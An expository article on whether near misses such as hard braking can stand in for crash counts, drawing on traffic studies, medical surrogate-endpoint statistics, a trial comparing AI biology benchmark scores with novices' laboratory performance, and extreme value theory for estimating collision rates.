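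If the crash-to-near-miss ratio were constant, $\beta$ would be 1, because twice the hard braking would mean twice the crashes. On the natural-log reading, a Virginia segment with twice the hard braking of an otherwise similar one has about 41 percent fewer crashes per braking event. Noise in the braking data may explain part of this shortfall, because random error in a predictor usually pulls its coefficient towards zero. The data cover one month, and Google altered them slightly to protect privacy. Even so, the published coefficients don't support estimating crashes by multiplying a hard-braking count by a fixed ratio.

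The evidence gives more support for using near-miss counts to rank roads. When Li and colleagues sorted road segments into ten groups by their rate of hard braking, average crash rates generally rose from group to group on every type of road. However, segments with no recorded hard braking had slightly more crashes than those with the lowest nonzero rates. Most of the segments with none had too little traffic to produce an event in a month, so a count of zero did not mean that the road was safe.

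The study's featured example is a merge between two freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area that had more than 80 crashes in ten years. Its rate of hard braking was over 70 times the Californian freeway average and in the top 1 percent of the state's segments. But Li and colleagues chose it for its high crash rate, and about 1,000 segments in their Californian sample would fall in that top 1 percent. An agency deciding where to send engineers would need to know how many of the others were dangerous too. In the model, California's coefficient of 0.02 means that a hard-braking rate 70 times the average multiplies expected crashes by only about 1.09 ($70^{0.02}$), while the presence of a ramp multiplies them by about 3.5.

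The dates limit the result further. The hard braking data are from September 2025, but the crashes span about ten years, and nearly all of them happened before the braking. Traffic volumes came from the latest two months. If an agency rebuilt a junction in 2022, the model would compare braking at the new junction with crashes at the old one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch limits their findings to things that change slowly, such as road layout and local driving habits. The study therefore does not test whether a recent rise in hard braking gives early warning of more crashes, which is what "leading" in its title suggests.

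### Moving a ratio between regions

The gap between the states is about ten times its standard error, so chance cannot explain it. Li and colleagues suggest differences in traffic, infrastructure and driving behaviour, but did not test these explanations. Other coefficients also differ. Each extra lane is associated with 42 percent more crashes in Virginia and 4 percent more in California, and a ramp with 1.7 times as many crashes in Virginia and 3.5 times as many in California. Part of the gap could also come from how the regression handled segments without hard braking. The logarithm of zero is undefined, and the paper does not state what value these segments received.

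The simple averages also differ between the states. On controlled-access highways, drivers in both states braked hard about 0.003 times per mile, but California had 5.07 crashes per million miles and Virginia had 2.11. An agency that applied Virginia's ratio of crashes to hard-braking events to California would forecast fewer than half of the crashes on California's controlled-access highways. The ratio also varies by road type within California, from about 0.25 crashes per 1,000 hard-braking events on local roads to 1.7 on controlled-access highways.

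*Evaluating Harsh Braking Events as a Surrogate Measure of Crash Risk*, published in March 2026, avoids the mismatch in dates because its data, about 45,000 police-reported crashes on New Jersey interstates and 8.5 million vehicle records, all come from July to December 2024. Its threshold for harsh braking was about 0.2 g (1.8 m/s²), much lower than Google's. On one-mile segments, each additional harsh-braking event was associated with about 1 percent more expected crashes.

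The New Jersey figure cannot be compared directly with Google's, because it gives the change in crashes for each additional event, while Google's gives the change for a proportional increase in events. In New Jersey, doubling the events on a segment would go with 10 percent more crashes if the segment started with ten events, but 170 percent more if it started with 100. Harsh braking also clustered around toll plazas and complex interchanges, where drivers have to slow down anyway. The association is positive in all three states, which is encouraging for using these events to find dangerous roads, but an agency would need local crash data to estimate how large the association is on its own roads.

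### Counting near misses or counting traffic

Traffic volume raises both near-miss and crash counts, so it may explain much of the association between them across places. Oppe's (1977) review of the early research, *Traffic Conflict Analysis, a Road Safety Research Technique*, found no substantial relation between conflicts and accidents. The relation was stronger when researchers counted only serious conflicts, and Oppe suspected that traffic volume played an important part.

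Johnsson (2020), in *Surrogate Measures of Safety with a Focus on Vulnerable Road Users*, compared near misses with a count of traffic encounters. The project filmed 26 signalised intersections in seven European countries for about three weeks each, but the countries' crash records were not comparable. A model of crashes between cyclists and right-turning vehicles made Denmark look 17 times safer than Sweden at the same traffic volume, and Johnsson thought under-reporting was a likely reason. The final test used nine Scandinavian intersections and 24 hours of video analysis. Johnsson estimated each site's expected crashes by combining a regression model with the site's own crash record, then compared these estimates with three counts: all encounters between cyclists and turning vehicles, encounters with a low time to collision (TTC), and encounters with a low post-encroachment time (PET).

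| Daily count | Association with expected crashes, as reported | Correlation calculated from the published site figures |
|---|---|---|
| All encounters | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| TTC under 3 s | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| TTC under 1.5 s | 0.05 | −0.13 |
| PET under 3 s | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| PET under 1 s | 0.00 | −0.16 |

As reported, neither measure clearly beat a plain count of encounters. Johnsson concluded that near misses may have predicted crashes mainly because they reflected the amount of traffic. But the published site figures give a different order, with TTC ahead. Nine sites are too few to settle the matter, especially since two Swedish intersections account for three quarters of the expected crashes.

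In both columns, the strictest thresholds did worst, contrary to the theory that more severe events should be closer to crashes. For TTC, the likely reason is a shortage of events. Each site had 0.8 to 3 encounters a day with a TTC under 1.5 seconds, so chance dominated the counts. A looser threshold gives steadier counts but includes more ordinary traffic. At a PET of under 5 seconds, the near-miss count was practically a traffic count, with a correlation of 0.99 with the number of encounters.

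Dividing near misses by encounters removes the effect of traffic volume. On this measure, TTC matched Johnsson's crash model better than PET did. The model ranked the Danish intersections as safest. TTC fits that ranking, falling below 3 seconds in 9 percent of Danish encounters, 16 percent of Norwegian ones and 17 percent of Swedish ones. PET reverses it, falling below 2 seconds in 88 percent of encounters in Denmark, 65 percent in Norway and 51 percent in Sweden. But the ranking may partly reflect differences in crash reporting, because even the Scandinavian model gave Denmark 82 percent fewer crashes than Sweden at equal traffic.

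In a second test, which did not depend on crash records, Johnsson compared the three Danish intersections, which had painted cycle lanes, with three Dutch ones where the cycle track was set back from the road. Earlier research suggested that the Dutch design was more dangerous for cyclists, and drivers also turned faster there. As expected, TTC fell below 3 seconds more often in Dutch encounters (29 percent) than in Danish ones (8 percent). PET again gave the opposite of the expected result, falling below 2 seconds in 71 percent of Dutch encounters and 85 percent of Danish ones. Johnsson notes that good evidence on cycling infrastructure is scarce, though the evidence on speed is stronger.

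Johnsson calls a measure "relatively valid" if it shows which of two places is safer without showing by how much. This is a lower standard than Hauer and Garder's, and it is enough for an agency choosing which junction to rebuild first. The agency could not use such a measure to estimate how many crashes the rebuilding should prevent.

### Why less hard braking need not mean fewer crashes

Arora and Li aim to find out whether frequent hard braking "causally links" to a high crash rate, but a regression across roads cannot establish causation. At the Bay Area merge, vehicles joining and leaving the freeway cross paths within about 100 metres, which could cause both the braking and the crashes. If so, lengthening the merge might reduce both, whereas persuading drivers to brake more gently would not make the merge any safer.

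Penalising hard braking could even increase crashes, because hard braking often prevents them. Suppose that drivers at a merge face 1,000 emergencies a year, brake hard in 990 and crash in the other 10. If an app that penalises hard braking makes them hesitate in another 10 emergencies, and they crash each time, hard braking falls by 1 percent and crashes double. Hard braking would also fall if the app instead persuaded drivers to leave larger gaps, but in that case emergencies and crashes might fall too.

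The same reasoning applies to a driver or an automated system. Arora and Li say their results don't support conclusions about the risk of driving behaviour independent of location. A car that brakes hard twice as often as another may be following too closely, or it may be responding properly to hazards the other car misses. Neither Google's coefficients nor New Jersey's can show which explanation is correct.

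To test whether reducing a near-miss measure reduces crashes, researchers have to observe a change that affects the measure and then count crashes too. Johnsson cites a 2013 study by Sacchi and colleagues that compared conflict-based and crash-based before-and-after evaluations of the same kind of change. Even if a measure predicted the effect on crashes correctly in several such studies, that would support using it only for similar changes, since a measure that works for rebuilt junctions might still fail for new braking software.

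## Statistical tests of a surrogate

Comparisons across roads don't show whether changing a surrogate measure changes the outcome it stands for, a question medical researchers have studied for decades. A trial of heart-rhythm drugs showed how badly a correlation can mislead. Heart-attack survivors often have extra beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and survivors with many of these beats are more likely to die suddenly. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the beats, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved them on that evidence, although nobody had shown that they prevented deaths.

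The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) checked. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), researchers recruited 2,309 patients who had at least six extra beats an hour after a heart attack. They gave each patient a trial drug and kept the 1,727 whose arrhythmia it suppressed. They then assigned these patients at random to an active drug or a placebo, so the drugs had already succeeded on the surrogate in everyone they compared. These were the results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months:

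| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and nonfatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |

The researchers stopped this part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, so the death rate was 2.4 times as high on the drugs. *The meta-analytic framework for the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Molenberghs, Burzykowski and colleagues, 2008) describes a more than threefold rise in overall mortality, but the trial's 3.6-fold figure applies only to arrhythmia deaths and cardiac arrests.

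Extra heartbeats had the same appeal as near misses. If a damaged heart caused both the extra beats and the deaths, suppressing the beats with drugs would not have changed the number of deaths. Deaths rose, so the drugs must also have done harm that the count of extra beats did not reflect.

### Prentice's criteria

In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, Prentice (1989) proposed a strict definition, under which a measure is a surrogate only if testing whether a treatment affects the measure is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome.

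In driving, the treatment could be a software version. Suppose an operator randomly assigns the old or new version to its cars and divides their driving into blocks of 10,000 kilometres. For each block, $Z$ is the version, $S$ the number of near misses and $T$ the number of crashes. In *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000) state the criteria as four conditions, in which $f$ is a probability distribution.

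| Condition | Formula | Meaning for a software update |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the surrogate | $f(S \mid Z) \neq f(S)$ | The update changes near misses |
| Effect on the outcome | $f(T \mid Z) \neq f(T)$ | The update changes crashes |
| Prognosis | $f(T \mid S) \neq f(T)$ | Near misses help to predict crashes |
| Capture | $f(T \mid S, Z) = f(T \mid S)$ | For blocks with the same number of near misses, the version makes no difference to crashes |

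Almost any sensible surrogate meets the prognosis condition. The capture condition is much harder to satisfy, because it fails if the treatment affects the outcome by any route that bypasses the surrogate.

Prentice's example of breast cancer screening shows why. Researchers wanted to use diagnoses of advanced cancer in place of deaths. The definition of "advanced" had to meet two competing requirements. It had to be broad enough that women without such a diagnosis had almost no risk of dying from breast cancer, and narrow enough that women with one faced the same risk whether or not they had been screened.

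A near-miss threshold must be loose enough that driving without a near miss carries almost no risk of a crash, but strict enough that a near miss is equally dangerous under both versions of the system. Raising a time-to-collision (TTC) cut-off from 1.5 to 3 seconds makes the first requirement easier to meet but the second harder, because a wider range of events then counts as near misses and the new version can change their mix more. Prentice suggests recording more about the surrogate event, which for near misses would mean separate counts by severity and type.

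A surrogate is also valid only for particular treatments. In Prentice's example, blood pressure might stand in for heart disease when researchers compare blood-pressure drugs, but probably not when they compare cholesterol drugs. Likewise, near misses might be a fair way to compare two braking settings but a poor way to compare two camera systems.

Testing the criteria requires enough crash data from both versions to detect a difference. An operator with that much data already knows which version crashes more and no longer needs the surrogate to compare them. The capture condition is also hard to confirm, because a test that finds no remaining difference between versions may have too little data. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for trial reports, calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use.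 Prentice was also "somewhat pessimistic", and pointed to a large prevention trial in which improvements in blood pressure, smoking habits and cholesterol did not bring the expected fall in deaths from heart disease.

### How near misses can halve while crashes rise

In an invented example, the old version of a car's safety system has 100 near misses per million kilometres, and one in 100 becomes a crash. The measure counts every event that crosses the threshold, including those that end in a crash. The new version has half as many near misses, and one in 100 still becomes a crash. But it brakes earlier, and other drivers sometimes hit the car from behind. The measure covers only what is ahead of the car, so it doesn't record these crashes.

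| Per million km | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses | 100 | 50 |
| Crashes that begin as a recorded near miss | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Crashes that the measure never records | 0 | 0.8 |
| All crashes | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The update reduces near misses by 50 percent and increases crashes by 30 percent. Three of the four Prentice conditions hold, since the update affects near misses, the update affects crashes, and blocks with more near misses have more crashes. The fourth, the capture condition, fails because the expected number of crashes in a block with $s$ near misses is $0.01s$ under the old version and $0.01s + 0.008$ under the new one.

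| Near misses in a 10,000 km block | Crashes per 1,000 such blocks, old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 | 18 |
| 2 | 20 | 28 |

The operator would detect the fall in near misses long before the rise in crashes. For an 80 percent chance of detecting each change at the usual 5 percent significance level, it would need about half a million kilometres of driving per version for near misses and about 200 million per version for crashes.

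A faster check is to count the crashes with no recorded near miss before them. In this example the old version has none, so driving each version about 10 million kilometres would probably be enough to expose the problem. The check would take longer in real traffic, because an old version would also have some of these crashes, as the drivers in the 100-Car study did.

### Conditions that rule the paradox out

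The statisticians Chen, Geng and Jia described this pattern in 2007 and called it the surrogate paradox. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) defines it in terms of average causal effects, which makes it more troubling than a misleading correlation. In the paradox, the treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate causes better outcomes on average, but the treatment still makes the outcome worse.

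Tyler VanderWeele, a biostatistician, later traced the paradox to three sources. The treatment may cause harm by a route that bypasses the surrogate, as in the example above. A confounder such as heavy rain may raise both near misses and crashes, making the causal link between them look stronger than it is. Or the treatment may improve the surrogate in different cases from those where the surrogate affects the outcome.

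This mismatch can occur even if a recorded near miss precedes every crash. Suppose an update cuts near misses on motorways, where one in 1,000 becomes a crash, from 90 to 30 per million kilometres, but raises those at junctions, where one in ten does, from 10 to 15. Total near misses fall by 55 percent, while crashes rise from 1.09 to 1.53 per million kilometres. The combined count hides the rise at junctions, which separate counts for motorways and junctions would show.

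*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives a set of conditions, from work by Parast and colleagues, that together exclude the paradox. They are written for outcomes where higher is better. Reversed for near misses and crashes, with superscript 0 for the old version and 1 for the new, they are:

1. Under each version, more near misses go with more crashes: $P(T^a > t \mid S^a = s)$ rises with $s$.
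2. The update does not make high near-miss counts more likely: $P(S^1 > s) \le P(S^0 > s)$ for every $s$.
3. At the same near-miss count, the new version is no more likely to crash: $P(T^1 > t \mid S^1 = s) \le P(T^0 > t \mid S^0 = s)$ for every $s$.

The proof takes one line:

$$P(T^1 > t) = \sum_s P(T^1 > t \mid S^1 = s)\,P(S^1 = s) \le \sum_s P(T^0 > t \mid S^0 = s)\,P(S^1 = s) \le P(T^0 > t).$$

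The first inequality holds because the new version is no worse at any given count. The second holds because the update shifts blocks towards lower counts, where crashes are rarer.

This condition is easier to satisfy than Prentice's capture condition, because it allows the new version to be safer than the old one at the same near-miss count. An operator can check the link between near misses and crashes in old records, and can measure the fall in near misses within weeks. But the most important evidence, that the new version is no more dangerous at the same count, is hard to get. It requires crash data from the new version or a convincing account of every way the update could cause a crash.

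Some people may be worse off even when average harm falls. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) finds that, for a surrogate with only two values, this cannot happen if the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. An update that makes cars safer for their occupants but more dangerous for cyclists behind them would not meet that requirement.

### The share of an effect that a surrogate explains

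Since no test can prove that a surrogate captures the whole effect, Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, proposed estimating how much it captures. If $\beta$ is the treatment's effect on the outcome and $\beta_S$ is the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate, the proportion explained is

$$PE = 1 - \frac{\beta_S}{\beta}.$$

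A trial of a cholesterol-lowering drug in 3,806 men recorded 130 heart attacks and deaths from heart disease in the treated group and 168 in the placebo group. Adjusting for cholesterol levels after one year reduced the estimated treatment effect from −0.261 to −0.131, so cholesterol seemed to explain half of the effect. However, the 95 percent confidence interval for that proportion ran from 7 to 591 percent.

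An interval for $PE$ can reach 591 percent because $PE$ is not really a proportion. In two ovarian cancer trials, Buyse and colleagues estimated it at 134 percent, because the treatment effect changed sign after adjustment. In the software example, the update adds 0.3 crashes per million kilometres overall and 0.8 at a fixed number of near misses. The proportion explained is therefore $1 - 0.8/0.3$, or −167 percent, which is useful here as a warning but has no meaning as a share.

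The analysis also lacks precision. Freedman and colleagues found that it usually becomes informative only when the treatment effect is at least four times its standard error. At that size, the analysis would have up to a 92 percent chance of showing that a perfect surrogate explains more than half of the effect, but at most a 25 percent chance of showing that it explains more than three quarters.

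If an update cuts crashes by a fifth, it would take about 720 crashes on the old version and 580 on the new for the reduction to reach four standard errors. At one crash per million kilometres on the old version, each version would have to drive about 720 million kilometres. Waymo's driverless cars have driven about 437 million kilometres across all versions.

### Associations within and between trials

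A single trial gives only one pair of effects, one on the surrogate and one on the outcome. Buyse and colleagues therefore combined many trials and measured two associations. For patient $j$ in trial $i$, their model is

$$S_{ij} = \mu_{Si} + \alpha_i Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{Sij}, \qquad T_{ij} = \mu_{Ti} + \beta_i Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{Tij},$$

where $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ are the treatment's effects on the surrogate and the outcome in that trial. The individual-level association is the squared correlation between the two error terms, and the trial-level association is the squared correlation between the two effects:

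$$R^2_{\text{indiv}} = \frac{\sigma_{ST}^2}{\sigma_{SS}\,\sigma_{TT}}, \qquad R^2_{\text{trial}} = \frac{d_{ab}^2}{d_{aa}\,d_{bb}}.$$

Here $\sigma_{SS}$ and $\sigma_{TT}$ are the variances of the errors, and $\sigma_{ST}$ is their covariance. The $d$ terms are the corresponding variances and covariance of the effects across trials.

For an operator, $R^2_{\text{indiv}}$ measures whether blocks with more near misses also have more crashes under the same version. $R^2_{\text{trial}}$ measures whether the updates that reduced near misses most also reduced crashes most. A developer choosing between versions needs $R^2_{\text{trial}}$, which cannot be inferred from $R^2_{\text{indiv}}$.

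*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, a paper on cancer trials, reports that candidate surrogates usually do well at the patient level but less often at the treatment level. It attributes the gap to direct treatment effects, confounding, and doctors changing a patient's treatment in response to the surrogate.

The individual-level figure can also be low for a good surrogate when the outcome is rare. Under the old version in the example, every crash begins as a recorded near miss, yet $R^2_{\text{indiv}}$ is only 0.01. If near misses occur independently at a constant rate, and each has the same chance $p$ of becoming a crash, then $R^2_{\text{indiv}}$ equals $p$ regardless of block length. The original model assumes normally distributed measurements, so crash counts need one of the later versions of the model, which handle other kinds of data.

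Buyse and colleagues found that time until the disease progressed was a good surrogate for survival in ovarian cancer, with an $R^2_{\text{indiv}}$ of 0.89 and an $R^2_{\text{trial}}$ of about 0.95. For an eye disease, they found that vision after six months was an unreliable surrogate for vision after a year, with values of 0.48 and 0.69 respectively.

The ovarian cancer result came from only four trials, so the researchers split the two largest by treatment centre to get 50 units. An operator could split the data from one update by city. But every city would be testing the same update, so a high correlation would show only that the update's effects on near misses and crashes varied together from city to city, not that a different update would follow the same pattern.

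Using too few units can also make a surrogate look much better than it is. Molenberghs and colleagues analysed five schizophrenia trials and got an $R^2_{\text{trial}}$ of 0.96 when each trial was one unit. When each of the 176 investigators who had treated the patients was one unit, the value fell to 0.59. Neither figure is fully reliable, since five points can fall close to a line by chance and some investigators treated only two patients.

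### How many software versions a test would need

In simulations by Buyse and colleagues, their full model often failed to produce an answer with ten trials. When effects varied little between trials, it produced one in 44 percent of runs with ten trials, 83 percent with 20 and 98 percent with 50. These results suggest using at least 20 updates, and preferably 50, although simpler models can work with fewer.

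The number of updates needed also depends on how strong a correlation the operator wants to establish. According to *Surrogate threshold effect based on a meta-analysis*, IQWiG, the German institute that assesses medical treatments, accepts a surrogate if the lower confidence limit for the trial-level correlation is above 0.85. By the standard formula for a 95 percent interval, an observed correlation of 0.95 would pass with 15 updates, but a correlation of 0.90 would need 86.

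Measuring the effect of each update also requires enough crashes. With 50 crashes on each version, an update that changed nothing could easily appear to cut crashes by a third or raise them by nearly a half. Even at that precision, measuring 20 successive updates would require 21 versions and 1,050 crashes. At one crash per million kilometres, the versions would have to drive 1,050 million kilometres, or 2.4 times Waymo's total. Pooling several operators' records would help, provided they used the same near-miss rule.

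Individual updates in such a series will often appear to have inconsistent effects on near misses and crashes. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* simulated cancer screening trials in which the surrogate was valid. The trials had a 76 percent chance of detecting an effect on the surrogate but only a 37 percent chance of detecting one on deaths. An update that reduces near misses without a detectable change in crashes is therefore not enough on its own to discredit the measure.

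### The smallest improvement that predicts a benefit

Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, proposed measuring the smallest effect on the surrogate for which the prediction interval for the outcome excludes zero. A developer can use this threshold to estimate how far near misses must fall before a reduction in crashes is likely, which a correlation alone does not show.

It can be calculated from a line fitted through past trials. *Using Bayesian Evidence Synthesis Methods to Incorporate Real-World Evidence* describes a model by Daniels and Hughes in which the effect on the outcome has mean $\lambda_0 + \lambda_1\alpha$ and standard deviation $\psi$. A perfect surrogate has $\lambda_0 = 0$, so that no change in near misses implies no change in crashes. It also has a slope $\lambda_1$ other than zero, and $\psi = 0$, so that prediction is exact. If effects are logarithms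 of rate ratios, a reduction is negative, and the threshold for a 95 percent interval is

$$\alpha^* = -\frac{\lambda_0 + 1.96\,\psi}{\lambda_1}.$$

Suppose past updates give $\lambda_0 = 0$, $\lambda_1 = 0.8$ and $\psi = 0.15$. Then $\alpha^* = -0.37$, so near misses must fall by at least 31 percent. If $\psi$ were 0.4, they would have to fall by at least 62 percent. Uncertainty about the fitted line raises both thresholds, and with few past updates the required reduction could be larger than any real update achieves. IQWiG uses this method when the correlation is neither clearly high nor clearly low.

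The threshold is more practical than a correlation because a developer can compare it directly with a planned update. But it does not protect against an update that works in a new way. With $\psi = 0.15$, the line would predict a 43 percent drop in crashes for the update in the paradox example, with an interval from 23 to 57 percent, but crashes actually rose by 30 percent. The interval reflects only how much past updates varied, and none of those updates led other drivers to run into the car.

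### The same encounter under both versions

A subtler fault of Prentice's capture condition is that it compares different sets of driving. If the new version removes the easy near misses, the remaining ones will be more dangerous on average than the old version's. A block with two near misses under the new version may then have involved harder traffic than a block with two under the old one, even though the operator assigned the versions at random.

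Frangakis and Rubin addressed this in 2002 with the idea of a principal surrogate, which Weir and Taylor (2022) explain in *Informed decision‐making*. Each patient has two potential values of the surrogate, $S(0)$ without the treatment and $S(1)$ with it, and two potential outcomes, $T(0)$ and $T(1)$. The measure is a principal surrogate if, for every value $s$,

$$T(0) \text{ and } T(1) \text{ have the same distribution among patients with } S(0) = S(1) = s.$$

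This test requires that the treatment have no effect on the outcome in patients whose surrogate it would leave unchanged. For driving, an update should not affect crashes in encounters where the old and new versions would give the same near-miss reading. The paradox example fails this test because some encounters that produce no recorded near miss under either version lead to a rear-end crash only under the new one.

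In medicine, nobody can observe both potential values for the same patient, so analysts rely on assumptions that the data cannot fully check. Developers of driving software can get closer, because they can replay a recorded encounter in simulation with each version of the software. The result is only as reliable as the simulated behaviour of other road users. The simulation may produce rear-end crashes that a real driver would have avoided if the driver behind follows the recorded path regardless of what the car does, and it will miss real crashes if that driver always brakes in time.

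### Benchmark scores and a laboratory trial

Researchers have also compared a surrogate with its outcome for AI models that answer questions about biology. Developers and governments worry that these models could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. Testing people in a laboratory is slow and expensive, so much of the evidence comes from fixed sets of questions, called benchmarks. Leading models have outscored experts on several of them.

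In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured laboratory performance directly. They recruited 153 novices for 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and leading AI models, chosen for their scores on relevant benchmarks. The main outcome was completing three tasks that model the core steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

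| Result | Internet and AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that access to the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The benchmark scores had suggested a larger benefit, but the trial does not show that there was no benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 and 40 percent, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

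They suggest several reasons for the gap. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer. Some laboratory skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. In each case, the outcome depends on something the benchmark does not measure, although the trial was not designed to test each explanation.

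The trial contained a second surrogate, measured in the same people as the outcome. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each participant got. The group with AI models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, but one fewer person in that group completed the core sequence. A developer who looked only at the steps would have reported a consistent benefit. That benefit may be real, since people who get further might finish with more time, and only nine people in the trial completed the sequence.

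The trial provides only one comparison for testing benchmarks, as a single software update would. It used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate. To learn whether higher benchmark scores lead to more completed laboratory work, researchers would have to repeat the trial with models whose scores differ widely.

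## Estimating collision rates from near misses

The statistical tests of a surrogate all need crash data, which a developer with a new system doesn't have. Extreme value theory (EVT), the statistics of rare extremes, can estimate a collision rate from a record that contains no collisions. It uses both the number of near misses and how close each came to a collision. If events become rarer in a regular way as they become more severe, an analyst can extrapolate from the recorded near misses to the point of contact.

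Civil engineers were the first to apply extreme value theory. Åsljung (2017), in *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory*, gives the example of a coastal barrier. Its designers may have ten years of sea-level records, but the barrier has to last perhaps a hundred, so they must estimate how far the water could rise above the highest level on record.

### From the worst readings to a collision rate

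One method divides the record into equal blocks, such as years, and keeps only the highest reading in each. For time to collision (TTC), where low values are dangerous, analysts put a minus sign in front of each reading, so that the highest value is the worst and contact is at zero. If every block contains many readings, the block maxima approximately follow the generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution. This works for most distributions of ordinary readings, much as averages tend towards the normal distribution. The probability that a block's maximum stays below $x$ is

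$$G(x) = \exp\left\{-\left[1 + \xi\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\},$$

where $\mu$ sets the location of the curve, $\sigma$ its scale and $\xi$ its shape. The chance of a collision in a block is $1 - G(0)$.

The shape parameter $\xi$ determines how quickly values become rarer as they get more extreme. If $\xi$ is positive, they become rarer slowly and have no upper limit. If $\xi$ is negative, there is a fixed upper limit, and values beyond it have zero probability under the model.

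Keeping one reading per block wastes data, because a day with five close calls counts the same as a day with one. The peaks-over-threshold method instead keeps every event beyond a cut-off $u$. The amounts by which these events exceed the cut-off approximately follow the generalised Pareto distribution, which has the same shape $\xi$ but its own scale $\sigma$. If $k$ events exceed the cut-off in $T$ hours, and a collision corresponds to the value $x_c$, then

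$$\text{collisions per hour} = \frac{k}{T}\left[1 + \xi\,\frac{x_c - u}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}.$$

The first factor is the near-miss rate. The second is the crash-to-near-miss ratio, which comes from the fitted curve instead of from crash records.

The calculation assumes that events are independent, so a long spell of tailgating should not count as ten near misses. It also assumes that the process is stable, meaning that the same mix of roads, weather, traffic and software produces both the recorded events and future collisions. Finally, it assumes that crashes lie on the same tail as near misses, meaning that a crash is a more extreme event of the same kind. An analyst can space events apart to make them more independent, and can compare parts of the record to look for instability, but cannot tell from a record without collisions whether crashes lie on the same tail.

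### A small change in shape

Suppose a fleet records 200 events with a TTC below 1.5 seconds in 10,000 hours. On the negated scale, the cut-off is −1.5 and contact is 0. If the fitted scale is 0.4 and the shape is −0.2, the chance that an event ends in a collision is

$$\left(1 - 0.2 \times \frac{1.5}{0.4}\right)^{5} = 0.25^5 \approx 0.00098.$$

Multiplying by 200 gives about 0.2 collisions in 10,000 hours, or one every 51,000 hours. The table repeats the calculation for other shapes.

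| Shape $\xi$ | Expected events below 1.0 s | Expected events below 0.5 s | Hours per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 53 | 11 | 5,500 |
| −0.2 | 47 | 6 | 51,000 |
| −0.25 | 45 | 4 | 3.3 million |
| −0.3 | 42 | 2 | no collision ever |

These curves predict similar numbers of near misses but very different collision rates. Changing the shape parameter from −0.1 to −0.25 makes collisions 600 times rarer, but it lowers the expected number of events with a TTC below one second only from 53 to 45, a difference that chance could easily produce. At −0.3, the curve stops at a TTC of 0.17 seconds, so the model gives collisions zero probability.

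Two hundred events are too few to estimate the shape precisely enough. By the standard large-sample formula, the standard error of the shape estimate is $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{k}$, or about 0.057 here, which gives a 95 percent interval from −0.31 to −0.09. The scale estimate tends to shift to offset part of an error in the shape, but even allowing for that, the shapes in this interval imply anything from about one collision every 12,000 hours to none.

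Narrowing the margin on the shape to 0.05 either way would take nearly 1,000 events, or about 49,000 hours of driving. If the shape really is −0.2, the expected number of real collisions in that time is about one. Reports should give the full interval for such an estimate and results for several cut-offs, because a single figure leaves out most of the uncertainty.

### Rear-end collisions in a 250,000 km test

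Åsljung and two colleagues tested the method on human drivers, whose collision rate they could look up. *TRUST-ME* (Nilsson, Åsljung and Fredriksson, 2018) summarizes the results. Test drivers covered about 250,000 km, mainly in Germany and Sweden, in cars with a forward radar and camera. The researchers kept only peaks at least 30 seconds apart, about 130,000 for the brake threat number (BTN) and 140,000 for TTC, and checked the most extreme ones on video. They extrapolated TTC to zero, where the cars touch, and BTN to 1, where braking can no longer prevent a collision.

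Using time to collision (TTC), the method predicted that these cars would never hit the vehicle ahead. Three automatic procedures for choosing the cut-off gave values between 2.43 and 2.48 seconds, and even the pessimistic end of the confidence interval did not include a collision. A smaller test over 21,000 km had given the same result.

BTN produced finite estimates, though they varied with the cut-off. The braking figures below follow from the researchers' assumed maximum of 9.82 m/s².

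| BTN cut-off | Required braking at the cut-off | Estimated km per rear-end collision | Lower limit of the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 1.7 m/s² | 3.0 million | 1.22 million |
| 0.206 | 2.0 m/s² | 1.5 million | not stated |
| 0.26 | 2.6 m/s² | 5.7 million | 0.83 million |
| 0.351 | 3.4 m/s² | over 10 billion | 2.8 million |

Measures of closeness to an unavoidable collision extrapolate better than measures of closeness to contact, because BTN reaches 1 at the point of no return at any speed, while the TTC at that point depends on the closing speed. If a car can brake at 7.06 m/s², as before, and is closing on a vehicle moving at a steady speed, that TTC is about 1.8 seconds at a closing speed of 25 m/s and under 0.4 seconds at 5 m/s.

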